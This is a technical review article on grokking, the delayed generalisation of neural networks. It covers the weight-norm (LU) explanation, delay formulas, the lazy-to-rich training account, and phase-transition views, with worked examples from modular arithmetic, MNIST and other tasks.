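# Why neural networks generalise late: phase-transition and weight-norm explanations of grokking

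## Grokking and the ideas used to explain it

Grokking is delayed generalisation in a neural network, where generalisation means good performance on unseen data. The network fits its training data early, does badly on unseen data for a long time afterwards, and then comes to do well on it without any change to the data or the training procedure. Machine-learning researchers normally expect performance on unseen data to level off or get worse once a network has fitted its training set, and many stop training at about that point. Anyone who did so with a network that was going to grok would judge it a failure. The name comes from a verb that Robert Heinlein coined in the novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, meaning roughly to understand something thoroughly.

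### The first report

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described the effect in small networks that they trained to complete arithmetic tables. One example is addition modulo the prime 97, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. The table covers the numbers 0 to 96 and has 97 × 97 = 9,409 cells. They trained the network on a random fraction of the cells and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input did not show the number's digits or that 14 comes after 13.

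The network was a very small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. In the best-known run, it was trained on half the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved before step 100,000 and reached the same level only near step 1,000,000.

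In the experiment behind that figure, Power and colleagues removed weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights, defined below) and allowed ten times their usual number of steps, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. However, delays were typical of all their operations when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise in the time allowed. With more data, the training and test curves ran closer together.

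The delay was very sensitive to the amount of data. On a table of the 120 ways to reorder five objects, with 25–30% of the cells used for training, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40–50%, while the time to fit the training cells stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. For the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never generalised within the training budget, even with 95% of the table, and in effect only memorised their training cells.

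In a network that has generalised on modular addition, the internal vectors for the numbers can form a closed loop, so that adding a fixed amount means moving a fixed distance around it. Power and colleagues saw such a loop when they plotted the output-layer weights of a network trained on modular addition. They found such structure easier to see in networks trained with weight decay.

### Loss, weight norm and weight decay

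Write the network as a function $f(w,x)$ of its weights $w$ and an input $x$. The training loss is the average error over the $n$ training examples. With squared error it is

$$L_{\text{train}}(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert f(w,x_i)-y_i\rVert^2 ,$$

where $y_i$ is the correct output. For addition modulo 97, the output is a list of 97 numbers, and the correct one has a 1 in the position of the right answer and 0 everywhere else. The test loss is the same average over held-out examples. Accuracy is the share of examples for which the largest of the 97 outputs is in the right position.

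Gradient descent lowers the training loss by changing the weights in small steps, $w \leftarrow w-\eta\nabla L_{\text{train}}(w)$, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. This rule does not use the test loss. An explanation of grokking therefore has to identify something that keeps moving the weights in a direction that lowers the test loss when the training loss and its gradient are small.

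One candidate is weight decay. The weight norm, $\lVert w\rVert$, is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the weights. Weight decay of strength λ multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, on top of the ordinary update:

$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w-\eta\nabla L_{\text{train}}(w).$$

If the gradient is negligible, the weight norm after $t$ steps is $(1-\eta\lambda)^t$ times its starting value, or approximately $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay coefficient. Power and colleagues mostly used $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$, so decay alone would remove a thousandth of each weight per step and halve the norm in about 690 steps. In practice, the gradient counteracts the decay whenever smaller weights start to worsen the fit to the training data.

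The starting norm matters as well. Software libraries draw the initial weights at random from a standard distribution, and the initialisation scale $s$ multiplies all of them. A network with $s=2$ begins with twice the usual weight norm.

### Lazy and rich training

Close to its starting weights $w_0$, a network behaves almost like a linear model:

$$f(w,x)\approx f(w_0,x)+\nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

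The gradient $\nabla_w f(w_0,x)$ has one entry for each weight, equal to the rate at which the output on $x$ changes as that weight changes. The approximation is linear in the weights but can still be a complicated function of the input. The entries of this gradient are the approximation's features, the quantities that the model computes from $x$ and combines into an answer. The random starting weights fix these features, and training changes only the proportions in which the model combines them.

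The neural tangent kernel follows from a single training step. Suppose the network has one output, and gradient descent takes a step on one example $x'$, with loss $\tfrac12(f(x')-y')^2$. The weights move by $-\eta\,(f(x')-y')\,\nabla_w f(w_0,x')$. Put that into the linear approximation, and the output on any other input $x$ moves by

$$-\eta\,(f(x')-y')\,K(x,x'),\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot\nabla_w f(w_0,x').$$

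The kernel $K$ measures how far a correction on one input carries over to another, and in the linear approximation it never changes.

Modular addition shows why a fixed kernel can be a poor basis for generalisation. The sums 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 have the same answer, so a useful kernel would treat them as similar. But the symbols are arbitrary and the starting weights are random, so in a very wide network the initial kernel can depend only on which symbols two sums share. It makes 3 + 5 no more similar to 2 + 6 than to 10 + 20, since neither pair shares a symbol. The sums 3 + 5 and 3 + 6 do share one, but their answers differ. A model confined to this kernel can therefore fit the training sums and still have little basis for predicting the held-out ones.

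In lazy training, the linear approximation stays accurate throughout. The output changes a great deal while the gradients, and so the features, hardly change. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change the gradients, and the network learns features that suit the task. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, list several ways to make training lazier: widening the network, enlarging its initial weights, shrinking the target values, or multiplying the network's output by a large factor α, the output scale. When α is large, a tiny movement of the weights produces a big change in the output, so the network can fit its data before the weights have moved far.

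Lazy training is mathematically convenient because theorists can solve a linear model, but the solution applies only to networks whose features stay fixed. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that a theorem about this regime may explain why wide networks converge without explaining feature learning.

### Order parameters and first-order transitions

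The remaining ideas come from physics. An order parameter is a measurable quantity whose value identifies the phase of a large system. Density is an order parameter for water and its vapour, because it is high in the liquid and low in the vapour.

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, use this example to introduce the mathematics. For a system of size $d$ (the number of particles, say), the probability of finding the order parameter at a value Φ has the form

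$$p(\Phi)\propto e^{-d\,S(\Phi)},$$

where the function $S$ does not grow with $d$. The system is most likely to sit where $S$ is lowest, and size makes the preference overwhelming. If two values of Φ differ in $S$ by only 0.01, then with $d=1{,}000$ the better one is already about 22,000 times as likely, and a glass of water has vastly more than a thousand molecules.

In a first-order transition, $S$ has two separate low points. As an outside condition such as volume or temperature slowly changes, the higher one comes down until the two are level. Once it drops below the other, the order parameter jumps, even though $S$ has changed smoothly throughout. In a second-order, or continuous, transition, the order parameter changes without a jump. For example, when iron cools through the temperature at which it becomes magnetic, its magnetisation grows continuously from zero.

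When a piston compresses water vapour at a fixed temperature, the pressure rises until the liquid state is as favourable as the vapour. If all the vapour condensed at once, the pressure would drop and the liquid would no longer be favourable. So only enough condenses to keep the two states equally favourable, and further compression condenses more until no vapour is left. While both states are present, the water is in a mixed phase. Its average density rises gradually as the piston moves in, but any small portion of it is either liquid or vapour.

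In the network version, the order parameter is a property of a single neuron, such as the overlap between its incoming weights and the direction in the data that the network has to find. Neurons that have specialised to the task correspond to the droplets. The outside condition is the amount of data, the noise in training or the width of the network. The theory describes networks that have trained long enough to reach equilibrium, so training time is not one of its variables.

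### Accuracy curves and loss curves

A sudden jump on a graph can come from the choice of what to plot rather than from a sudden change in the network. Kumar and colleagues distinguish grokking in accuracy from grokking in loss. Grokking in accuracy is a sharp rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy has risen. In grokking in loss, the training loss falls at first while the test loss stays level or rises, and the test loss falls only later.

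In one run, Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on addition modulo a small prime, without weight decay. Training accuracy became perfect after about 2,000 passes through the data, when the training loss was near 0.06. Test loss fell below that value after 3,000 to 4,000 passes, which is when test accuracy rose. Until then, test accuracy had stayed flat near zero, even though test loss had been changing throughout.

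The effect of measurement is larger in regression, where the network predicts a continuous quantity and there is no natural cutoff for a correct answer. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) trained a "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network. To get an accuracy curve, they counted a prediction as correct if its error was below 0.01.

How such a mark acts on a smooth curve is something Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, worked out exactly for a linear student and teacher. In their model the prediction errors follow a normal distribution whose variance is the loss $L$. If a prediction passes when its squared error is below ε, the accuracy is

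$$A=\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{2L}}\right),$$

where erf is the standard error function, which here gives the share of a normal distribution that lies within $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both losses fall tenfold every 1,000 steps and that the test loss is always 100 times the training loss. The formula then gives these accuracies:

| Step | Training loss | Training accuracy | Test loss | Test accuracy |
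|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10ε | 25% | 1,000ε | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | ε | 68% | 100ε | 8% |
| 2,000 | ε/10 | 99.8% | 10ε | 25% |
| 3,000 | ε/100 | 100% | ε | 68% |
| 4,000 | ε/1,000 | 100% | ε/10 | 99.8% |

Levi and colleagues conclude that in their setting grokking is "an artifact of the definition of accuracy". The training and test losses fall at the same constant rate throughout, even though the network appears to have done little more than fit its training data at step 2,000 and appears to generalise by step 4,000.

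Kumar and colleagues found the same weakness in the student–teacher task of Liu and colleagues. They plotted a single training run with several accuracy thresholds, and it seemed to grok under some but not others, even though training and test loss fell together. *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* (2024) proposes fitting the same S-shaped curve to training and test accuracy to measure the timing and steepness of each rise, but these measurements still depend on the accuracy threshold the researcher chooses.

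The choice of accuracy threshold does not explain away the original discovery. In the division run of Power and colleagues, the test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it started to fall, and no choice of threshold could produce that reversal. The difference between accuracy and loss matters more for the later work, where a delay in accuracy alone is weaker evidence that anything changed inside the network. The choice of threshold also affects comparisons of how long the delay lasted. Power and colleagues timed generalisation at 99% accuracy, while Liu and colleagues and Levi and colleagues used 95%.

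### Three explanations

Liu and colleagues attribute the delay to the weight norm. In their account, a network that starts with large weights can fit its training data immediately, but it generalises only after weight decay or some other pressure has reduced the norm to a range where the test loss is low. Kumar and colleagues propose that the network first fits the data lazily, using its initial features, and generalises when it later learns better ones. Rubin and colleagues treat grokking as a first-order phase transition in the trained network, in which neurons specialised to the task appear once there is enough data to make the specialised state as favourable as the unspecialised one.

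These accounts overlap, since large initial weights also make training lazy and specialised neurons are a form of learned feature. They differ on whether the weight norm has to fall at all and on what sets the length of the delay. The linear models of Levi and colleagues also make it unclear whether a network needs to learn features to grok. It is also unclear how far a theory of equilibrium can explain a delay in time.

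## Different responses of training and test loss to the weight norm

Liu and colleagues explain grokking by comparing how training loss and test loss depend on the weight norm. With a small training set, a network can reach near-zero training loss at almost any sufficiently large weight norm, but its test loss is low only within a limited range of norms.

### The L and the U

The loss of a network with thousands of weights is a surface in thousands of dimensions. Liu and colleagues reduce it to a curve by fixing the weight norm at a value $r$ and minimising the training loss over all the directions in which the weight vector can point:

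$$w^*(r)=\underset{\lVert w\rVert=r}{\arg\min}\;L_{\text{train}}(w),\qquad \tilde L_{\text{train}}(r)=L_{\text{train}}(w^*(r)),\qquad \tilde L_{\text{test}}(r)=L_{\text{test}}(w^*(r)).$$

The quantities with a tilde are the reduced losses. Both are evaluated at the weights that minimise the training loss for a given norm, so the reduced test loss measures how well a network generalises once it has fitted the training data as closely as it can at that norm. To compute the curves, Liu and colleagues take an ordinary optimisation step, rescale all the weights so that the norm returns to $r$, and repeat. They train separately for each value of $r$ and leave weight decay out of the loss.

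The reduced training loss is L-shaped, falling steeply as $r$ increases and then staying near zero. The steep part occurs because very small weights produce very small outputs. For example, in a three-layer network without bias terms, made of ReLU neurons, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, halving every weight divides the output by eight. At a small norm, the network may therefore be unable to produce the 1 that the training data require. Above a certain norm, many different settings of the weights fit the data.

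The reduced test loss is U-shaped. At small weight norms it is high because the network cannot fit either the training or the test data. At large norms it is high even though the training loss is near zero, because training settles on one of the many solutions that fit the training examples but do badly on others. Test loss is low in between, in a range of norms that Fort and Scherlis described in 2019 as a spherical shell in the space of weights and named the Goldilocks zone. Liu and colleagues call the combination of the training and test loss curves the LU mechanism.

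### Why a large starting norm produces a delay

Suppose the network starts with a weight norm $r_0$ well above $r_c$, the norm at which it would generalise. Gradient descent finds a solution near the starting point that fits the training data. This solution lies in a valley of equally good fits, along which the gradient of the training loss is almost zero. Unless something else moves the weights along the valley, they stay where they are and the network never generalises.

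Weight decay supplies the pressure. When the training gradient is negligible, the norm after $t$ steps is $r_0e^{-\eta\lambda t}$. Setting this equal to $r_c$ and solving for $t$ gives the delay:

$$t\approx\frac{\ln(r_0/r_c)}{\eta\lambda}.$$

Liu and colleagues first write the formula in continuous time, without the learning rate η, so the result must be divided by η to give training steps. Suppose the initialisation scale is $s=2$ and the network generalises when its norm has fallen to the standard starting value, $s=1$. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.03, the delay is 0.693/0.000009, or about 77,000 steps. With λ = 1, it is about 2,300. The delay depends much less on the starting norm than on the weight decay λ, because the norm enters the formula through a logarithm. At λ = 0.03, each further doubling of the starting norm adds another 77,000 steps, whereas halving λ doubles the whole delay.

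A network that starts below $r_c$ has no such delay, because the training loss there is high and its gradient pushes the norm up towards the range where both losses are low. The L-shaped training loss curve is steep to the left of $r_c$ and flat to the right, so training quickly raises a norm below $r_c$ but barely lowers one above it. However, starting weights that are too small make the network hard to train, and weight decay that is too strong shrinks the weights towards zero.

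The formula assumes decoupled weight decay, in which the optimiser multiplies the weights directly by 1 − ηλ. AdamW does this. It is a variant of Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. Adding a penalty on the squared norm to the loss has the same effect under plain gradient descent, apart from a possible factor of 2 in the definition of λ. The two methods differ under Adam, because Adam also divides the penalty's gradient, which is λ times the weight. Once that term dominates, Adam divides it by roughly its own size, so the weight moves by about η per step almost regardless of λ. The delay would then hardly depend on λ.

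Even with AdamW, the formula is only approximate. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) derives a delay with the same logarithmic form, but the contraction rate fitted to its AdamW runs was about 1.41ηλ instead of ηλ. The formula therefore predicts how the delay scales better than it predicts the delay's exact length.

### The teacher and student

Liu and colleagues first tested the mechanism on their student–teacher task. Both networks had five inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, five outputs and tanh activations, which flatten out for large inputs. Each network had about 11,000 weights, and the student had only 100 training examples. The teacher had standard random weights. As $s$ increased, the student's reduced training loss fell until $s$ reached about 1 and then stayed near zero, while its reduced test loss was lowest near $s=1$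 and rose on either side.

In the next experiment, students trained for 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 with their weight norm free to change. Those that started at $s=0.5$ generalised quickly at every strength of weight decay, λ. As the loss landscape predicts, those that started at $s=2$ failed to generalise without weight decay, generalised late with λ = 0.03, and generalised much sooner with λ = 1.

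A finer sweep of λ from 0.03 to 1, again from $s=2$, tests the delay formula. The number of steps to 95% training accuracy did not depend on λ, while the number to 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to it. This matches the formula, which predicts a delay about 33 times as long at λ = 0.03 as at λ = 1. The predicted 77,000 steps at λ = 0.03 fits within the run's 100,000 steps, but any λ below about 0.023 would have put generalisation past the end. The paper names the optimiser only as Adam, but the inverse proportionality is what one would expect from decoupled weight decay, not from a penalty in the loss whose gradient Adam rescales.

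Two features of the experiment weaken the agreement as evidence. The teacher's own weights solve the task perfectly and have norm $s=1$ by construction, so we would expect the student to generalise best near that norm. Kumar and colleagues also showed that the accuracy curves depend on the error threshold. The dependence on λ is harder to dismiss, but it shows only that weight decay controls how fast the student's predictions improve.

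### Inducing grokking on images, reviews and molecules

Liu and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, to predict grokking where it does not normally appear. They computed the reduced training and test errors for many combinations of weight norm and number of images. At the standard norm, both errors were low. At a larger norm with few images, the training error stayed low but the test error rose. Adding images at the larger norm lowered the test error again, because more data widened the range of norms at which the network generalised.

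The landscape suggested that using fewer training images and larger starting weights should produce grokking. Liu and colleagues cut the training set to 1,000 images, enlarged the starting weights and trained a three-layer ReLU network with AdamW and squared error. The network fitted the training images quickly, but its test accuracy improved much later. The time to generalise rose rapidly as they reduced the training set towards a critical size, much as Power and colleagues had found on arithmetic tables. The region of low test error on the landscape is shaped like a thumb, and its tip marks the training-set size below which the network cannot generalise at any weight norm.

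A reviewer suspected that this result depended on using squared error, since classifiers more often use cross-entropy, which is based on the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. Liu and colleagues repeated the work with cross-entropy and found the same effect in a milder form. The range of good norms was wider, so they had to multiply the starting weights by 100, and they used only 200 images. Test accuracy rose early to 30–40%, stayed there for a long time and then climbed to 75%, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. Generalisation was still delayed, but the network had learnt something useful about unseen digits well before the late rise.

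The signal was weaker again on IMDb, a set of 50,000 film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. Liu and colleagues used an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time. Trained on 1,000 reviews with $s=6$ and λ = 1, it fitted them within about 100 steps but began to generalise only at around step 1,000. The delay formula gives a similar figure: at the stated learning rate of 0.001, decay alone would take about 1,800 steps to bring the norm from 6 to 1. However, the LSTM that did not grok had standard starting weights and no weight decay, so this comparison does not separate the effect of the starting norm from that of the decay.

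With the full set of reviews, the reduced training and test errors had similar U shapes, so there was no range of weight norms in which the network fitted its training data but failed on the test data. Liu and colleagues concluded that the LU mechanism could not produce grokking in this case.

The hardest case for the delay formula is QM9, a database of small molecules. A graph network, which takes in a molecule as a set of linked atoms, was trained to predict polarisability, a measure of how easily an electric field displaces the molecule's electrons. With 200 training molecules and $s=3$, the test loss dropped sharply at around step 10,000. With standard starting weights there was no grokking. Because the delay appears in the loss, an accuracy threshold can't have created it. But neither network had any weight decay, and with λ = 0 the formula gives an infinite delay. Liu and colleagues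 infer that training contains some implicit regularisation, a preference for certain solutions that is not written into the loss. That may be right, but the delayed drop is their only evidence for it in this experiment. The result supports a link between large starting weights and late generalisation, but it doesn't show that weight decay, or even a falling norm, explains the link.

### Removing the delay from modular addition

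If the mismatch between the two losses causes the delay, keeping the network out of the range where they differ should remove the delay. Liu and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113 with a one-layer transformer, a setting close to the one where grokking was discovered. The transformer's reduced losses had the L and U shapes for relative norms between 0.1 and 4. Liu and colleagues also showed that the network had to train on about a quarter of the addition table to generalise.

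In an ordinary run with standard starting weights, AdamW and λ = 1, the weight norm rose to a peak while the network was overfitting, then fell below its starting value as the network generalised. The LU account would predict this pattern, but the correlation doesn't show whether the falling norm caused the generalisation or merely accompanied it.

Liu and colleagues obtained better evidence by holding the norm constant. They started the same kind of transformer at $s=0.8$ and rescaled its weights throughout training. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together, and the delay nearly disappeared. Constraining the norm can therefore largely remove grokking from the task on which researchers first saw it, and the network does not need a period of high norm to find the solution that generalises.

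The same run seems to conflict with the idea that generalisation requires the norm to fall, because the norm was constant. The result is still consistent with the LU mechanism if 0.8 is already within the good range. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) ran a sharper test on modular addition by also holding the norm at higher values. Their networks still generalised, but later when the norm was larger.

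### Why arithmetic groks without enlarged weights

Liu and colleagues had to enlarge the initial weights to produce grokking on MNIST, whereas on arithmetic tables it appears with standard initial weights. To explain the difference, they describe the loss landscape in terms of both the weight norm and the quality of the network's internal representation of its inputs.

In a toy model of ordinary, non-modular addition, an embedding turns each number $i$ into a value $E_i$, and a decoder has to identify $i+j$ from the sum $E_i+E_j$ alone. If the values $E_i$ are evenly spaced in numerical order, every pair with the same answer gives the decoder the same input. For the numbers 0 to 9, the decoder then has to learn the answers for only 19 inputs, one for each possible answer. If the values are random, it has to learn the answers for 55 inputs, one for each unordered pair, and inputs with the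 same answer are unrelated.

The decoder therefore needs larger weights to fit the data with a random embedding than with an orderly one. So Liu and colleagues say that a standard starting norm can be about right for the random embedding at the start of training but too large for the orderly one at the end. A network with standard starting weights can then end up in the same position as one whose starting weights were deliberately enlarged.

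To draw the landscape, they mix the two embeddings:

$$E=m\,E_{\text{random}}+(1-m)\,E_{\text{linear}}.$$

The number $m$ is the messiness of the representation, 1 for the random embedding and 0 for the orderly one. For each combination of norm and messiness, both are held fixed and only the direction of the decoder's weights is trained. The training loss depends only weakly on messiness, while the test loss depends on it strongly. Training loss is high at small norms and low at large ones, and the boundary between the two regions slopes because a messier embedding needs a larger norm to reach low training loss.

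In this picture, training begins on the high-loss side of the boundary and quickly crosses to the side where the decoder fits its examples. The gradient is then close to zero, so the embedding stops changing and weight decay shrinks the norm, whose logarithm falls at the constant rate ηλ. When the network gets back to the boundary, the training loss begins to rise, and its gradient pushes towards a larger norm and a more orderly embedding. The push towards a larger norm stops the network from crossing back into the high-loss region. Together, weight decay and the gradient move the network slowly along the boundary until it reaches the orderly embedding and generalises.

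The length of the delay follows from the geometry. Let $L$ be the total distance the network has to travel in log norm, $h$ the messiness it has to lose, and θ the angle between the boundary and the norm axis. The slide along the boundary covers a length $h/\sin\theta$, and a distance $h\cot\theta$ in log norm. That leaves $L-h\cot\theta$ for the stretch before the boundary. On the boundary only part of the decay acts in the direction of motion, so the speed drops to $\eta\lambda\cos\theta$. Adding the two times gives

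$$t=\frac{L-h\cot\theta}{\eta\lambda}+\frac{h/\sin\theta}{\eta\lambda\cos\theta}=\frac{L+h\tan\theta}{\eta\lambda}.$$

If the network has no messiness to remove, $h=0$ and the result reduces to the earlier formula, because $L$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the two norms. The term $h\tan\theta$ is the extra time the network takes to improve its representation, and it grows without limit as the boundary becomes steeper.

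Liu and colleagues use the slope to explain why more data shortens the delay. They drew the boundary for training sets of 25, 35, 45 and 55 examples. With 45 and 55 examples, the boundary led to the solution that generalises. It was less steep with 55, so the formula gives a shorter delay for that set. With 25 or 35, the boundary did not reach that solution, which would mean the network never generalises however long it trains.

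One MNIST experiment used an artificial "orderly" representation that replaced every pixel of an image with the digit the image shows, so that a picture of a 2 became a grid of 2s. The experiment mixed these grids with the real images. Training and test loss behaved alike across the loss landscape, and neither depended much on the mixture. Raw pixels are already a good enough representation for decent test accuracy, so a network with standard starting weights does not need a long search for a better one. On arithmetic tables, by contrast, the representation determines whether test accuracy is perfect or no better than guessing.

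The MNIST landscape used all 60,000 images, though, and Liu and colleagues had already found that training and test loss differ less when data are plentiful. Some of the contrast with arithmetic may therefore come from the size of the training set rather than the representation.

They describe the path through the landscape as a "thought experiment". It assumes that the direction of the decoder's weights adjusts almost instantly while the norm and embedding change slowly, and that the embedding moves in a straight line from random to orderly. The derivation also gives the embedding and decoder the same learning rate. A real network need not satisfy any of these assumptions, so the formula is best read as showing which quantities lengthen the delay. In this revised explanation, weight decay still controls the speed, but the network generalises because its representation improves.

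### How well the landscape describes training

In the abstract of their preprint, Liu and colleagues call the mismatch between training and test loss "the cause for grokking". In the abstract of the version published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they call the dependence on weight norm "a cause", a weaker claim that is easier to defend.

The U shape is not guaranteed, and Liu and colleagues describe it as "empirically common rather than provably universal". In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) constructed a case in which a smaller norm hurts generalisation. They trained a simple network for linear classification from large starting weights with small weight decay, on data chosen to suit its early solution. The network reached perfect training and test accuracy, but with longer training its test accuracy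 suddenly dropped, which they call "misgrokking". Whether a falling norm helps therefore depends on whether the task has a low-norm solution that generalises.

The L shape has exceptions too. The training loss rose again at large norms with the full set of film reviews, and with the transformer at relative norms above 4. In principle it should not rise, and Liu and colleagues suspect the optimiser failed to find the minimum. If so, the test loss at those norms was also measured on a poorly trained network, and part of the rise on the right of the U may reflect poor optimisation instead of overfitting.

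More fundamentally, the curves may not describe the path of a single training run, because each point comes from a network trained at one fixed norm. A network that starts at $s=2$ and shrinks to $s=1.5$ arrives with weights that already fit the data, and these may not resemble the solution found by a network trained at $s=1.5$ from the beginning. At large norms, many weight settings reach a training loss near zero, so the minimum that defines the reduced test loss is not unique, and the curve depends on which solution the optimiser reaches. Liu and colleagues treat the point where training converges as the global minimum, but acknowledge in a footnote that this is generally untrue when the loss surface is non-convex, as it is for neural networks.

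Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, call the explanation by Liu and colleagues appealing but informal. They make part of it rigorous by proving that training with very small weight decay λ has a fast phase followed by a slow one. They analyse gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become very small. The weights first move as they would without decay, until they reach a connected set of solutions that minimise the training loss. At times of order 1/λ, they begin to drift along this set in the direction that reduces their norm fastest.

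This drift differs from the uniform shrinking in the delay formula. Shrinking every weight by the same proportion would usually spoil the fit, and the training gradient would immediately correct it, so only the part of the shrinking that preserves the fit remains. In this limit the norm can therefore fall no faster than $e^{-\lambda t}$, and the formula of Liu and colleagues gives the shortest possible delay after the fit, not the expected one. The theorem does not cover classification in which the weights would grow forever without weight decay, as they do when a network trained with cross-entropy can separate its classes perfectly. It also assumes nothing about the test data, so it proves that the norm falls late but not that the test loss falls with it.

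Lyu and colleagues come closer to explaining the whole effect. For classifiers with smooth activation functions, an initial output of zero, large starting weights and small weight decay, they prove that a sharp change occurs near time $(1/\lambda)\ln s$. This is the continuous-time form of the delay formula, with a target norm of $s=1$. They also found that larger starting weights or weaker decay postponed generalisation in an experiment on addition modulo 97, which used a two-layer ReLU network and plain gradient descent.

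Lyu and colleagues object to the weight norm as an explanation. In the ReLU networks they consider, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies every output by the same positive factor. The largest output stays the largest, so the same classifiers are available at every norm, and a large norm cannot prevent generalisation by restricting which ones the network can compute. With squared error, the size of the outputs also matters, which can explain why the test loss is high at small norms but not why it is high at large ones. Multiplying the incoming weights of a two-layer ReLU network's hidden units by ten and dividing their outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's output unchanged on every input, so a function that it can compute at one norm remains available at larger norms.

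The right-hand side of the U must therefore come from the solutions that training finds at a large norm, which Lyu and colleagues identify in their proof. While the norm is large, a tiny change in the direction of the weights can fit the data, so the network acts as a kernel classifier with its initial features. As weight decay shrinks the norm, the network needs ever larger changes of direction to keep fitting the data, until it can no longer rely on those features. Kumar and colleagues likewise argue that a large starting norm is associated with grokking because it makes training lazy.

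## Late feature learning: the change from lazy to rich training

If large starting weights delay generalisation by making training lazy, other ways of making training lazy should delay it too, even at the same weight norm. Kumar and colleagues based their explanation of grokking on this prediction.

While the linear approximation holds, gradient descent can move the weights only along the initial gradients of the network's output on the training examples. For a network with one output and $P$ training examples, this confines the weights to a flat region of at most $P$ dimensions around their starting values. Training finds a fit inside this region, and with squared error that fit is the solution of kernel regression, a standard linear method, using the initial kernel. A solution that generalises better may lie outside the region, and the network can reach it only after its gradients have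 changed.

Kumar and colleagues argue that generalisation is delayed when three conditions all hold. First, the labels must align poorly with the top eigenvectors of the initial kernel, which are the label patterns a lazy network learns fastest. If they aligned well, the network could already generalise using its initial features. Second, the training set must be large enough for the network to generalise eventually, but not so large that the test loss falls with the training loss throughout training. Third, training must begin in the lazy regime, because a network that learned useful features while fitting its data would generalise without delay.

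### A two-layer model

To study these conditions mathematically, Kumar and colleagues chose a small regression task. Each input $x$ is a list of $D$ random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/D$. The target is

$$y(x)=\tfrac12(\beta\cdot x)^2,$$

so the correct answer depends on the input only through its component along one fixed direction, β. The network has $N$ hidden neurons with incoming weights $w_i$:

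$$f(x)=\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(w_i\cdot x),\qquad \phi(h)=h+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}h^2 .$$

Here α is the output scale, and ε sets how strongly each neuron responds to the square of its input. The outgoing weights are fixed at 1, though the delay also appears when they are trained.

Two averages over the neurons describe everything the network computes. One is the mean weight vector $\bar w$, and the other is the matrix $M=\frac1N\sum_i w_iw_i^\top$, which records the directions in which the weights are large. Substituting them gives

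$$f(x)=\alpha\,\bar w\cdot x+\frac{\alpha\varepsilon}{2}\,x^\top Mx .$$

The target has the same value at $x$ and $-x$, so the linear part of the network cannot help on unseen data. A perfect network has $\bar w=0$ and $\alpha\varepsilon M=\beta\beta^\top$.

The kernel follows from differentiating the output. The gradient for neuron $i$ is proportional to $(1+\varepsilon\,w_i\cdot x)\,x$. Multiplying the gradients for two inputs and averaging over the neurons gives, apart from a constant factor,

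$$K(x,x')=(x\cdot x')\left[1+\varepsilon\,\bar w\cdot(x+x')+\varepsilon^2x^\top Mx'\right].$$

In a wide network at the start of training, $\bar w$ is zero and $M$ is the identity matrix, which leaves

$$K(x,x')=x\cdot x'+\varepsilon^2(x\cdot x')^2 .$$

A function $g$ is an eigenfunction of this kernel with eigenvalue $\lambda$ if averaging $K(x,x')g(x)$ over all inputs $x$ gives $\lambda g(x')$. For the linear function $g(x)=x_i$, only the first part of the kernel contributes. The average of $x_i^2$ is $1/D$, so the result is $x'_i/D$ and the eigenvalue is $1/D$. For the quadratic function $x_ix_j$ with $i \neq j$, the relevant term in $(x\cdot x')^2$ is $2x_ix_jx'_ix'_j$. The average of $x_i^2x_j^2$ is $1/D^2$, so the eigenvalue is $2\varepsilon^2/D^2$. The paper's main text has $2\varepsilon/D^2$, but the derivation in its appendix gives $2\varepsilon^2/D^2$.

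The remaining quadratic functions have the same eigenvalue, except for the squared length $|x|^2$, whose eigenvalue is $\varepsilon^2(1+2/D)/D$. A lazy network can therefore learn the part of the target that depends on the input's length sooner than the part that depends on the direction β.

With $D=10$ and ε = 0.1, the eigenvalue is 0.1 for linear functions and 0.0002 for the quadratic functions that carry information about β. A linear model removes each component of its error at a rate proportional to the eigenvalue, so it learns linear functions 500 times as fast as the required quadratic ones.

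### The range in which only feature learning generalises

Kumar and colleagues estimate the number of examples a lazy network needs as the inverse of the eigenvalue, which is $D^2/(2\varepsilon^2)$ for the direction-dependent part of the target. The estimate scales as $D^2$ because there are $D(D+1)/2$ independent quadratic functions of $D$ inputs, and a model with fixed features has to find the coefficient of each one from the data. The target contains only $D$ unknown numbers, the components of β, so with $D=100$ the model has to find 5,050 coefficients to learn a target defined by 100 numbers.

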